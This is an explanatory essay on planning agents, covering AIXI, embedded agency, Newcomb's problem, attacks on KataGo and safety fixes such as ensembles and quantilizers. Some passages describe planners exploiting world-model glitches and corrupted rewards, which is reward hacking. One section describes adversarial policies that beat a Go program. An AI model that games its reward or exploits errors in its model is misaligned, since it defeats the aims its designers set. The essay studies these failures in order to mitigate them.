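AIXI lives for m steps. At step k it takes an action aₖ, then receives an observation oₖ and a reward rₖ. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes its choice in one line:

aₖ = argmax Σ … max Σ [rₖ + … + rₘ] Σ 2^(−ℓ(q))

The last sum runs over programs q, each a candidate world that takes AIXI's actions as input and prints observations and rewards. A program counts only if it reproduces everything AIXI has seen so far. Its weight halves with every extra bit of its length ℓ(q), so if two programs fit the past, one that is three bits shorter counts eight times as much.

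The rest of the formula looks ahead to the end of AIXI's lifetime, choosing the best action at each of its turns (max) and averaging over the world's possible responses (Σ). AIXI therefore needs neither a terminal value nor a continuation policy. But the number of futures grows exponentially with the length of that lifetime, and infinitely many programs contribute to the probability of each one.

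No computer can carry this out. AIXI is only *limit-computable*, meaning a program can make guesses that eventually settle on the right answer, but nobody can tell when they have settled. Hutter describes a practical approximation, MC-AIXI-CTW, which combines Monte Carlo tree search with a predictor from data compression. It learned noughts and crosses, Pac-Man and simplified poker without being told the rules.

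AIXI is assumed to have unlimited computation and to stand outside its world. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare it to someone playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but doesn't believe that the game is simulating them. Nothing in the game can change how the player makes decisions. The two assumptions are connected because AIXI is harder to compute than any world it considers, so none of those worlds can contain an AIXI.

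### A planner inside its world

*Embedded Agency* (Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, 2019) describes the problems that arise when an agent is part of the world it reasons about. A planner has less memory than the world that contains it, so it can't store the world's exact state unless the world is very repetitive. Its model has to leave things out, so the true world may be missing from the possibilities it considers. The usual proofs that a learner's predictions converge on the truth require a *grain of truth*, meaning the learner gives the true world a probability above zero. Those proofs don't apply to a planner that is too small to represent the true world.

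Another problem is that planning takes time. In AIXI, the world stays still until the agent acts, but a drone flying at 10 metres per second moves 20 centimetres during a 20-millisecond decision. If it took 16 seconds to decide, as V-JEPA 2-AC does, it would move 160 metres. A planner can start its simulation from where it expects to be when the plan is ready, but it still has to decide how long to think, and that decision also takes time.

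An exact simulation of the world would have to include the computer running the simulation, which would be simulating itself, and so on. A program can contain a complete description of its own code, but the outer simulation can't finish until the inner one has. Even a perfect shortcut wouldn't always help, because a planner could look up what it was going to do and then do something else.

An agent that reasons about its own program can choose badly even when the choice is trivial. Demski and Garrabrant discuss an agent that can take either $5 or $10 and tries to prove what would follow from each. In ordinary logic, any "if" statement with a false premise is true. So if the agent takes the $5, the statement "if I take the $10, I get nothing" is true, and an agent that proves this statement first will take the $5. Planners that simulate copies avoid this problem because they set the copy's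 first action by hand. This works well as long as nothing else depends on how the planner makes its choice.

Wyeth and Hutter examine the most direct way to put AIXI into its world, treating its own actions as more data for the same programs to explain. They call the result joint AIXI. Because a program now gains weight by predicting the actions as well as the observations, the agent can fail to learn very simple rules. In their example, each reward repeats the agent's last action, 0 or 1. For some sequences of actions, the probability that joint AIXI's predictor assigns to the correct reward never stays close to 1.

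The example is a worst case, because no program can produce such a sequence and joint AIXI might never produce one either. Rescaling the agent's predicted probabilities to add up to 1 partly fixes the problem. They otherwise add up to less than 1, because some programs stall and print nothing more. With this change, the agent learns every environment without randomness, whatever actions it takes. Whether this also works for environments with randomness is an open question.

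### An agent that predicts its own actions

*Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau-Moya et al., 2023) defines an agent, Self-AIXI, that replaces most of AIXI's search with self-prediction. Self-AIXI learns a model of the world and, from its past actions, a model of its own behaviour. It estimates the return from taking each possible action now and then behaving as its self-model predicts, so it is in effect a rollout planner that uses its self-model as the continuation policy. It takes the action with the highest estimated return, and that action becomes new data for the self-model.

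The hope is that each small improvement enters the self-model and makes the next one possible. Catt and colleagues presented a proof that Self-AIXI converges to AIXI, and *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (Hayashi and Takahashi, 2025) built on that result. But the proof assumed that the agent's predictions are also sensible for actions it doesn't take. Catt and colleagues expected this to hold for all reasonable sets of hypotheses, with some exotic exceptions.

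Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, disproved this with a world that has two buttons. Pressing "up" gives a reward of R each time until the agent first presses "down", and nothing ever again after that. Pressing "down" gives nothing for the first k presses in a row and 1 for every press after that.

With k = 1, R = 0.85, a discount factor of 0.9, and returns scaled so that a reward of 1 at every step is worth 1, pressing "up" forever is worth 0.85. Switching to "down" for good gives no reward for one step but is worth 0.9, so it is the better plan. But if Self-AIXI's self-model predicts that it will always press "up", it expects that after pressing "down" now it would return to "up" and get no reward. "Down" therefore scores 0, and Self-AIXI presses "up", which confirms the self-model.

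All the agent's predictions about what will really happen can be correct in this case. It can have a perfect model of the buttons, and it does go on pressing "up", as its self-model predicts. It fails because the self-model also predicts that it wouldn't follow through after starting to press "down". Letting the agent choose more steps freely before the self-model takes over helps only if there are enough of them, and with these numbers it would need to choose 29 at once before "down" looked better. Meulemans and colleagues prove that for every fixed number of steps, some world of this kind defeats the agent.

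The proof relies on a hand-picked prior. The weight of a hypothesis depends on the programming language used to measure its length, and Meulemans and colleagues design a language that makes both the two-button world and the habit of pressing "up" extremely probable from the start. The counterexample therefore shows that convergence isn't guaranteed, but not that a typical Self-AIXI would get stuck. They also give a way to avoid the problem by letting the number of freely chosen steps grow without limit over time.

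Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, propose a simpler repair, a version of Self-AIXI that takes a completely random action with a small probability τ at each step. In the two-button world with k = 1, after one random "down", "up" no longer gives any reward and a second "down" gives a reward of 1 at once, so the agent presses "down" again. Kim and Lee prove that in the long run such an agent comes within a margin ε of the best possible return in every environment it considers, without the assumption that Catt and colleagues needed. The margin depends on τ. For AIQI, a related agent that predicts its own returns without a model of the world, they set τ to at most ε(1 − γ)/10. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, that is at most one random action in 10,000 on average.

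Both results hold because they concern different agents. Self-AIXI as first defined can get stuck, but the version that explores can't get stuck forever. The exploring version also does better than AIXI by this standard, since Lattimore and Hutter showed in 2011 that no deterministic agent can meet the standard for small ε. The standard is lenient in one respect, though, because it compares the agent with the best it could still do from its present situation, so a robot that has destroyed itself in a random experiment counts as optimal. The proof also assumes a grain of truth about the agent itself, meaning that the behaviours it considers possible include its own.

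### When planners simulate each other

Self-prediction gets harder when there are other planners. If A chooses by simulating B, and B chooses by simulating A, neither simulation ever finishes. Stopping at a fixed depth gives an answer, but the answer may depend on the depth. In the game of matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. The matcher wins if the coins agree, and the evader wins if they differ. If an evader shows heads, a matcher who simulates this evader also shows heads. An evader who simulates that matcher shows tails, and a matcher who simulates that evader shows tails. Two levels further on, the matcher shows heads again.

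In the theory of computation, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no program could settle. A *reflective oracle* answers questions such as "Does program M print 1 with a probability above p?", even if M consults the same oracle. It answers yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below. If the probability is exactly p, it may answer at random.

That last rule prevents contradictions. Meulemans and colleagues illustrate it with a "liar" program, which queries the oracle on whether the program will print 1 with a probability above one half, then prints 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Either fixed answer would be false. The only consistent solution is for the oracle to answer yes or no with equal probability, so that the program prints 1 exactly half the time. Fallenstein and colleagues proved in 2015 that an oracle with consistent answers to all such questions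 exists. In matching pennies, such an oracle leads both players to show heads half the time, which is also the standard solution in game theory.

*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) uses these oracles to solve a problem that Kalai and Lehrer posed in 1993. The problem is to find a large set of strategies that also contains the best responses of players who are uncertain which strategies in the set their opponents use. Earlier researchers had found only small sets and proved that certain kinds of solution are impossible. The new set contains every computable strategy.

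It follows that players who know the rules of a repeated game will learn to predict each other and end up close to a *Nash equilibrium*, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. Players who don't know the rules also end up close to one if they use *Thompson sampling*, which means drawing one hypothesis at random according to its current probability and acting as if it were true. These strategies are limit-computable, so an ordinary computer can approximate them more and more closely, though it can't compute how close the approximation is.

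This is better than having nothing computable, but it is far from a usable planner because the players must share the same oracle and have unlimited computation. Reflective oracles therefore handle self-reference but don't help a planner that is smaller than its world.

### Newcomb's problem

A planner can also go wrong by ignoring that someone has predicted it. The physicist William Newcomb devised the standard example, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent sees a clear box containing $1,000 and a closed box containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. It can take the closed box alone or both boxes. A predictor has already studied the agent, perhaps by running a copy of its program, and put the million in the closed box only if the predictor expected the agent to leave the clear one. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time.

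In a planner's model of this situation, the money is already in place, so the closed box has the same probability p of being full whatever the simulated copy does:

- Closed box alone: 1,000,000p
- Both boxes: 1,000,000p + 1,000

Taking both boxes always scores $1,000 more than taking only the closed one. If p, the probability that the closed box contains $1,000,000, is one half, the planner expects $501,000 from taking both. But agents that take both boxes find the closed one empty 99% of the time and average $11,000, while agents that take only the closed box average $990,000.

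Experience corrects only part of this. After many rounds the planner learns that its closed box is nearly always empty and lowers p to 1%. Its score for taking both boxes is then correct, at $11,000. But its score for taking only the closed box falls to $10,000, when an agent that regularly did so would average $990,000. The planner never takes only the closed box, so it never discovers this error. Even with a much less accurate predictor, taking only the closed box earns more on average, as long as the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time.

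Philosophers still disagree about what the agent should do. Under *causal decision theory*, the agent should take both boxes because its choice can't change what is already in them. The theory's defenders accept that such agents end up poorer. Under *evidential decision theory*, the agent should choose the action it would be happiest to learn it had taken, which is to leave the clear box and take only the other one.

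Meulemans and colleagues favour evidential reasoning for agents that are part of the world they predict. Their main example is a prisoner's dilemma between two identical copies of an AI agent. Suppose each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. If the agent thinks its copy will cooperate with a fixed probability q, it expects 1 + 4q from defecting and 3q from cooperating, so it defects, and so does its copy. An agent that predicts its own actions and its copy's together knows that they will match, so it compares 3 for mutual cooperation with 1 for mutual defection and cooperates.

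They also show that a preference for short programs leads agents to expect such similarities. A world with two copies of the same 1,000-bit program takes about 1,000 fewer bits to describe than one with two unrelated 1,000-bit programs, so it starts out vastly more probable. Evidential reasoning, however, can mistake a sign for a cause. People who take medicine are ill more often than people who don't, so a planner that treated taking medicine as evidence of its own illness might refuse it. Knowing its own symptoms would usually correct this, because taking the medicine would then give it no new evidence about its health.

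### Opponents that simulate a Go program

Opponents who predict a planner have already beaten some of the strongest game programs. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues attacked KataGo, a Go program that works much like AlphaZero and plays far better than any human. They trained an attacking program against a fixed copy of KataGo's network. Ordinary tree search assumes that the opponent chooses moves the same way the program does, but the attacker used KataGo's network to simulate KataGo's replies and its own network only for its own moves. KataGo still simulated a strong player like itself, who would never have played the attacker's strange moves.

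The attacker won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. It won by getting KataGo to build a ring of stones around one of the attacker's groups and then slowly surrounding the ring, not by playing good Go. KataGo evaluated the ring as safe until it was too late to save it. A strong amateur on the team learned the strategy and used it to beat top programs without help from a computer.

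KataGo's defense improved slowly with more search. The attacker still won 82% of 50 games when KataGo ran a million simulations per move, and 72% when it ran ten million. At AlphaZero's speed, ten million simulations would take about two minutes per move. The search relies on the same network that evaluates the ring incorrectly, so it detects the danger only when it reaches the capture.

Defences have had limited success. In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three. KataGo's developers had trained it on positions from the attack, but a newly trained attacker beat that version 91% of the time. Tseng and colleagues then alternated between training the defender and the attacker for several rounds, but a new attacker still won 81% of its games. They also built a Go program on a different type of neural network, and an attacker beat it 78% of the time.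 Each defence worked against the attacks it had been trained on, but most of the successful new attacks were variations on the ring.

These attacks are a harsh test because the attackers could query their victim's network and practise against it as often as they liked. But anyone who can download a program can do the same to it, and a planner that always reacts the same way is especially easy to simulate.

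### Could simulated copies matter morally?

The better a simulation predicts a mind, the more it may have in common with that mind. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks whether very detailed simulations of people could be conscious. If so, a powerful AI system studying human psychology might create trillions of conscious simulations, put them through many situations and delete them once they were no longer useful. Bostrom calls this *mind crime*. The argument assumes that the right computation is enough for consciousness, which many philosophers dispute.

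A simulated copy in AlphaZero is an arrangement of pieces on a board, and a simulated copy of a robot arm may be little more than a list of numbers that describe its joints. These copies contain nothing that resembles a mind, except perhaps in the policy that chooses their actions. Coding agents that run in duplicate sandboxes are different, because each discarded copy runs the same language model as the copy whose work is kept. If the agent has any moral status, the discarded copies have it too.

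Even a small chance could matter at this scale, since a planner that runs 9,000 rollouts per decision and makes 20 decisions per second simulates more than 15 billion copies a day. But planning seldom requires much detail. A delivery robot can avoid a pedestrian without simulating what the pedestrian feels. The question is harder for a planner whose success depends on predicting exactly how a particular person will think.

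## What keeps planning in an imperfect simulation usable?

Many planners work even though none has a perfect model of the physical world. Engineers make the planner replan after each new observation, keep its plans close to the model's training data, retrain the model on the planner's failures, or stop the planner from always taking its top-ranked plan. These fixes address different faults, and some interfere with each other.

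### Replanning when the old plan goes stale

Replanning after every step limits how far prediction errors can accumulate, but each new plan may need thousands of queries to a large model. Following each plan for longer saves queries but lets errors grow. In *AdaReP*, Cheng, Ma and colleagues (2026) derive a bound on the resulting loss. If the planner replans every m steps, the environment can amplify an early error at each step, so the loss can grow exponentially with m. The planner could instead replan whenever the deviation exceeds a fixed tolerance, but a tolerance that suits one part of a task may be too loose for another.

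AdaReP adjusts the tolerance as the robot moves. After every action, it does the following:

1. Measure d, the distance between the observed state and the state the plan predicted.
2. Estimate the local sensitivity L, which is how far the state moved divided by the size of the command.
3. Compute the tolerance ε = ε₀ exp(−αd − βL), with d and L averaged over the last few steps.
4. Replan if the latest d exceeds ε or the plan has run out. Otherwise, take the next action from the old plan.

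Suppose ε₀ = 5 cm, α = 0.2 per cm and β = 0.5, and a robot pushing a door open has drifted 1 cm from its plan. Far from the hinge, where L is 1, the tolerance is about 2.5 cm, so the robot continues. Near the hinge, a small push turns the door a long way. If L is 4 there, the tolerance falls to about 0.6 cm, so the robot replans.

Cheng and colleagues tested the method on a real robot arm that opened doors and pushed a T-shaped block. It succeeded in 36 of 50 trials, compared with 34 for replanning at every step, and used 83% to 91% fewer model queries, depending on the task. On the hardest task, moving and turning the block together, both succeeded in five of ten trials, but the method used 115,000 queries per episode and replanning at every step used 834,000. In simulation, the method cut queries by 55% for TD-MPC2 across 30 tasks, and by 59% and 35% for two models that predict images,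 with about the same performance.

Two extra successes in 50 could easily be luck, so the demonstrated benefit is the saved computation. Even the version that replanned at every step failed 16 times. Noisy or blurred images make the measured deviation larger than the real one, which triggers needless replanning and reduces the saving.

### Distrusting the model where it has little data

A new plan from the same model can repeat the same mistake. A planner can instead rely less on the model's predictions where they are likely to be wrong.

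One way to limit the effect of simulation errors is to keep rollouts short and start them from real states in the recorded data. If each step has an independent 1% chance of error, errors spoil 39% of fifty-step rollouts but only 5% of five-step ones. Because the starting states come from all stages of the task, short rollouts can still cover its later stages. This works well for training a policy or a terminal value. But a robot deciding what to do now has to start from its current state, so with a short horizon (perhaps the safe horizon, if the one-step error is known) it relies on the terminal value for most of the future.

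Another way is to train several models and penalize disagreement between them:

score = average prediction − κ × standard deviation of the predictions

where κ sets the degree of caution. Take the delivery robot again, with five models. All five give the long route a score of 6. Four models come from dry-weather data and give the short route 8.9, while the fifth has seen enough rain to give it −1. The average for the short route is 6.9, so a planner that only averages takes it. The standard deviation is about 4.0, so with κ = 1 the short route scores 3.0 and the robot goes the long way round.

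*Worst-case planning* goes further and gives each plan the lowest score that any model predicts for it. The short route then scores −1. The result depends heavily on which models are in the set, because one model with absurdly low predictions can rule out a good plan.

Both methods multiply the simulation work if every plan has to run in every model, and neither helps when the models share an error. If all five models had come from the dry month, they would all have given 8.9, and the robot would have ended up on the wet floor.

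Caution can also keep the robot from learning about uncertain options. Suppose a new shortcut is really worth 9, and the models' predictions average 9 with a standard deviation of 4. With κ = 1, the shortcut scores 9 − 4 = 5, so the robot takes the long route every day. It never collects data on the shortcut, so the predictions continue to differ.

In *SAFER*, a study of simulated self-driving cars, Qu, Huang and colleagues (2026) object to short rollouts, ensembles and uncertainty penalties in general. They argue that a planner that stays within its data can hardly drive better than the drivers who produced the data, and that when it goes beyond the data, it favours manoeuvres whose value the model overestimates. The argument is convincing but incomplete, because they don't measure how much improvement the cautious methods give up.

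They do prove something useful about which errors matter. Let e(a) be the amount by which the model overrates plan a, so that its score is S(a) = V(a) + e(a), where V(a) is its true value. If the planner chooses plan w when a* is really the best, then S(w) ≥ S(a*), and rearranging gives

V(a*) − V(w) ≤ e(w) − e(a*)

The loss from planning in an imperfect model can't exceed the difference between the model's errors on the chosen plan and on the best plan. In the dry-weather model, the short route is overrated by 9.9 and the long route by nothing, and the planner loses 7 by choosing the short route. So the model can be badly wrong about most plans without doing harm, as long as it is right about the best plan and the ones the planner would choose. The planner's own experience is a good source of data on the plans it would choose.

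### Retraining on failures

*Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* introduces RP1, a planner that starts with a plan of zeros and uses a small neural network to revise it eight times. After each revision, the world model predicts the outcome, and the network receives the outcome's estimated value and the slope of that value. RP1 uses 9 rollouts per decision, compared with 9,000 for the cross-entropy method.

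Nine rollouts leave little room for over-selection during a decision, but the network had learned to revise plans by training against the model's predictions, so it could learn to exploit them. The researchers examined failures on a task where an arm picks up a cube and moves it. They found that the LeWM world model predicted successful grasps when the gripper had missed, and that the cube became attached to the arm in these predictions. RP1 already limited its actions to within 2.5 standard deviations of those in the training data, but this didn't prevent the problem.

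The researchers then corrected the model in rounds:

1. Run the trained planners in the real environment (here a simulator) and record what happens, including the failures. Each round collected 3,600 episodes.
2. Mix these with the original expert recordings in equal parts and train the world model a little further.
3. Retrain the planner on the corrected model.

The table shows results for goals 25 steps away. A robot that does nothing succeeds in 56% of these tests, so the paper also reports a rescaled score, (success − 56)/(100 − 56), on which doing nothing scores zero.

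| World model | Success before | Success after | Rescaled before | Rescaled after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LeWM | 92.7% | 95.0% | 83.4% | 88.6% |
| PLDM | 85.3% | 93.3% | 66.6% | 84.8% |

All four figures rose, but they are two results, each on two scales. The PLDM planner's failures fell by more than half. The improvement for LeWM is three or four episodes in 150, so it could be chance, although false grasps also became much rarer. There is no comparison with a model given the same amount of extra data from another source, so it isn't certain that the gains came from using the planner's own failures.

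The researchers ran two rounds and kept whichever did better on separate validation episodes. The second round raised PLDM's success from 83% to 90% but did not improve LeWM's, which was 93.0% after one round and 92.8% after two. The paper reports no retrained results for goals 100 steps away and does not establish when exploitation returns. It probably does return sometimes, because the retrained planner still searches the corrected model for high scores.

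Missing a cube does no harm, but a car can't learn about collisions this way on a public road. SAFER takes its examples of failure from other drivers in a simulator. Qu and colleagues collected 22 million steps of driving, about half of it by an expert program and most of the rest by 13 partly trained versions of a similar program. They also deliberately made the expert's car brake too late or wait too long. The data contain 30,566 collisions. The expert program also recorded what it would have done at every step, so the data show both where mistakes lead and how to recover from them.

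A network learned from these collisions to predict the risk of each candidate plan. Ordinary training could have led it to treat braking as a cause of crashes, because drivers brake hard mostly when they are in danger. Qu and colleagues therefore penalized the network whenever adding braking to a plan raised the plan's predicted risk.

Each version was tested on 76 routes with three sets of traffic. The driving score is the share of the route completed multiplied by a penalty for collisions and other infractions. The last two columns are counts per 100 km.

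| Controller | Driving score | Routes finished without a collision | Pedestrians hit | Red lights run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Policy that imitates the expert, no planning | 0.65 | 39% | 19.5 | 1.3 |
| Planning with the world model | 0.62 | 38% | 20.6 | 5.7 |
| + penalty for predicted collisions | 0.70 | 50% | 12.7 | 4.3 |
| + retraining of the dynamics only | 0.72 | 49% | 14.7 | 1.0 |
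| + retraining of dynamics, reward and risk | 0.77 | 58% | 8.8 | 1.3 |
| + new data with more pedestrians | 0.80 | 62% | 5.5 | 1.6 |

Planning alone was no better than imitation, and the planner ran more than four times as many red lights. The collision penalty raised the driving score by 0.08. Retraining on 28 hours of the planner's own simulated driving added another 0.07 when it updated the predictions of movement, reward and risk. Updating only the movement predictions added 0.02, which could be chance.

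Retraining also improved the planner's score only in towns where it had driven during training, and left the score unchanged in the two new towns. The final version hit fewer pedestrians but got stuck in 11% of episodes, up from 6.6%, so its higher driving score may be chance. All of this was in simulation, where the planner had an overhead view of every nearby vehicle and pedestrian, and an expert was available to label the failures, which is not true of many tasks.

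### Shrinking scores and staying close to a trusted policy

The remaining repairs change how the planner uses its ranking without changing the model. The Bayesian correction for the optimizer's curse shrinks each score towards the average, and shrinks less reliable scores more. This is milder than subtracting a penalty, because a plan with a very unreliable score ends up looking average, whereas a large enough penalty puts it below plans that the model reliably predicts to be bad. Both methods need an estimate of the error in each score, and disagreement within an ensemble is a common but imperfect substitute.

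If nobody can estimate the errors, the planner can stay close to a policy that people already trust. SAFER always includes the imitating policy's own plan among its 135 candidates, so the best candidate never scores below that plan. But this guarantee covers only scores, and the first two rows of the table show that it can mean little for actual driving.

A planner can also add λ log D(a) to the score of plan a, where D(a) is the probability that the trusted policy would choose it. A plan that the policy chooses 1% of the time loses 4.6λ points. With λ = 1, such a plan can still score highest if the model overrates it by more than 4.6 points, and the planner then chooses it every time, 100 times as often as the trusted policy would. *When to use quantilization* makes the general point that if a mixture of imitation and optimization settles on one fixed action, there is no limit to the harm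 that action may do.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor proposed directly limiting how much more likely a planner is to choose a plan than a trusted policy would be. The trusted policy might be a model of what a person would do. A *quantilizer* sorts that policy's plans by score and picks one at random from the top fraction q, in proportion to how likely the policy is to choose each.

The guarantee has a short proof. Let Q(a) be the probability that the quantilizer chooses plan a. It confines itself to a fraction q of the trusted policy's choices, so each plan's probability grows by a factor of at most 1/q:

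Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q

Let c(a) ≥ 0 be the plan's hidden cost, meaning any harm that the score leaves out. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all plans gives

Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ D(a)c(a)

so the quantilizer's expected cost is at most 1/q times that of the trusted policy. With q = 0.01, the factor is 100. If the trusted policy causes an accident once in a million decisions, the quantilizer causes one at most once in 10,000. If the trusted policy causes one in a hundred, the bound is 100% and says nothing. Nobody needs to know which plans are harmful or why the score misses the harm, so the result covers errors in the model as well as errors in the goal.

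The quantilizer gets the highest expected score possible under its limit on probabilities, because it gives the best-scoring plans as much probability as the limit allows before giving any to other plans.

A planner can approximate this by sampling. *Explained simply quantilizers* suggests drawing N actions from the trusted policy and either taking the best or picking at random from the top few. If the planner takes the best, a plan can be chosen only if at least one of the N draws produces it, so the probability of choosing it is at most N × D(a). With 100 draws, this is the same bound as for a quantilizer with q = 0.01. The cross-entropy method has no such bound, because it moves its sampling distribution away from the original one in every round.

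In the earlier example, a glitch in the model gives one plan in 1,000 a huge false bonus, so the top-ranked of 10,000 random plans is worth about 0 on average. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 picks a glitched plan only 10% of the time, and its choices are worth about 2.4 on average. With a perfect model, though, the quantilizer's choices would average only 2.7, while the top-ranked of 10,000 plans would average 3.85.

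The example also shows why q is hard to set. At q = 0.001, the top fraction consists entirely of glitches, and the average value drops to 0. Demski and Garrabrant warn in *Embedded Agency* (2019) that lowering q seems to improve performance while it adds risk, until the method fails, possibly all at once. They also ask where a trusted distribution would come from.

The guarantee also covers only harm counted by itself, but people often know only that a policy does well on balance. Suppose 99 of a policy's 100 equally likely plans do hidden good worth 1 and the other does harm worth 99. The policy does no net harm, but a quantilizer with q = 0.01 may choose the harmful plan every time. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, worked out which strategy has the best guarantee in such cases. If hidden effects can be arbitrarily good or bad, only pure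 imitation has a guarantee. If they can be arbitrarily good but harm has a known limit, the best guarantee comes from either pure imitation or full optimization, not from anything in between.

Randomizing also fails if most of the high-scoring plans go wrong in the same way. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) gives an example in which the reward signal is falsely at its maximum in one state, and many routes lead there. Choosing at random among the best policies only changes the route to that state. The paper's alternative is to choose at random among high-reward states.

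Carey tested quantilizers on three games in which the stated reward differed from the real aim. In one, a simulated hopping robot earned reward for leaning forward, though the aim was to travel far without falling. The quantilizers imitated the top-scoring fraction q of human demonstrations. In all three games they beat agents trained to maximize the stated reward, but in two they did somewhat worse than plain imitation. In the hopping game, only the strictest version (q = 0.01) clearly beat imitation. The guarantee applied to only one game, Video Pinball, where imitation did better. These tests concern faulty rewards, but Carey notes that other researchers independently arrived at the same method for planning with a learned model.

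A quantilizer that can build other agents has no particular reason to make its successors quantilizers too, as *Embedded Agency* points out. *New paper* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of Taylor's work, offers a partial answer. A quantilizer will seldom hand its decisions to a maximizer if the trusted policy would hardly ever do so.

### Which repairs work together

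| Repair | Fault it addresses | Main cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Replanning | Errors that build up while the agent acts | Computation |
| Short rollouts | Model error that grows with the horizon | Reliance on the terminal value |
| Ensemble penalty, worst-case planning | Plans on which the models disagree | Good but unfamiliar plans |
| Retraining on failures | Model error where the planner goes | Real or staged failures |
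| Shrinking scores | Unequal reliability in the ranking | Estimates of each score's error |
| Quantilizing | Extreme errors in the ranking, whatever their source | The very best plans, and the need for a trusted policy |
| Subgoals, better terminal values | A horizon that is too short | Demonstrations or further training |

Many of these methods combine easily. SAFER replans ten times a second, keeps a trusted plan among its candidates, penalizes predicted collisions and retrains on its own driving. A quantilizer can rank plans by a score that already includes an ensemble penalty, because the proof doesn't depend on how the scores are calculated. The quantilizer also weakens the exhaustive search that Turner objected to. Choosing among a trained policy's proposals combines well with a quantilizer or an ensemble penalty, as long as the policy is sound.

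A penalty for disagreement makes the planner more cautious, but it also keeps the planner away from the places where new data would help retraining most. An engineer can lower the penalty while the robot practises somewhere safe and raise it before the robot starts work, but this assumes the practice area resembles the workplace. SAFER's unchanged score in unfamiliar towns suggests the resemblance has to be close.

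Replanning can undo a quantilizer's guarantee. With q = 0.01, each selection can make an action up to 100 times as likely as under the trusted policy, and these factors multiply each time the agent replans. A particular pair of consecutive actions can become 10,000 times as likely, and a particular sequence of five can become ten billion times as likely. The bound therefore soon becomes useless if the harm comes from an unusual combination of actions. If each action does its harm separately, the total expected harm stays within 100 times the trusted policy's, provided that the agent's earlier choices don't lead it into more dangerous situations. MIRI's summary also reports that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games.

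The agent could instead quantilize once, over complete policies that specify how to react to each observation. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* develops a version of this for problems with a finite number of states and gives an algorithm whose running time grows polynomially with the size of the problem. However, a robot that plans from camera images has far too many states to list.
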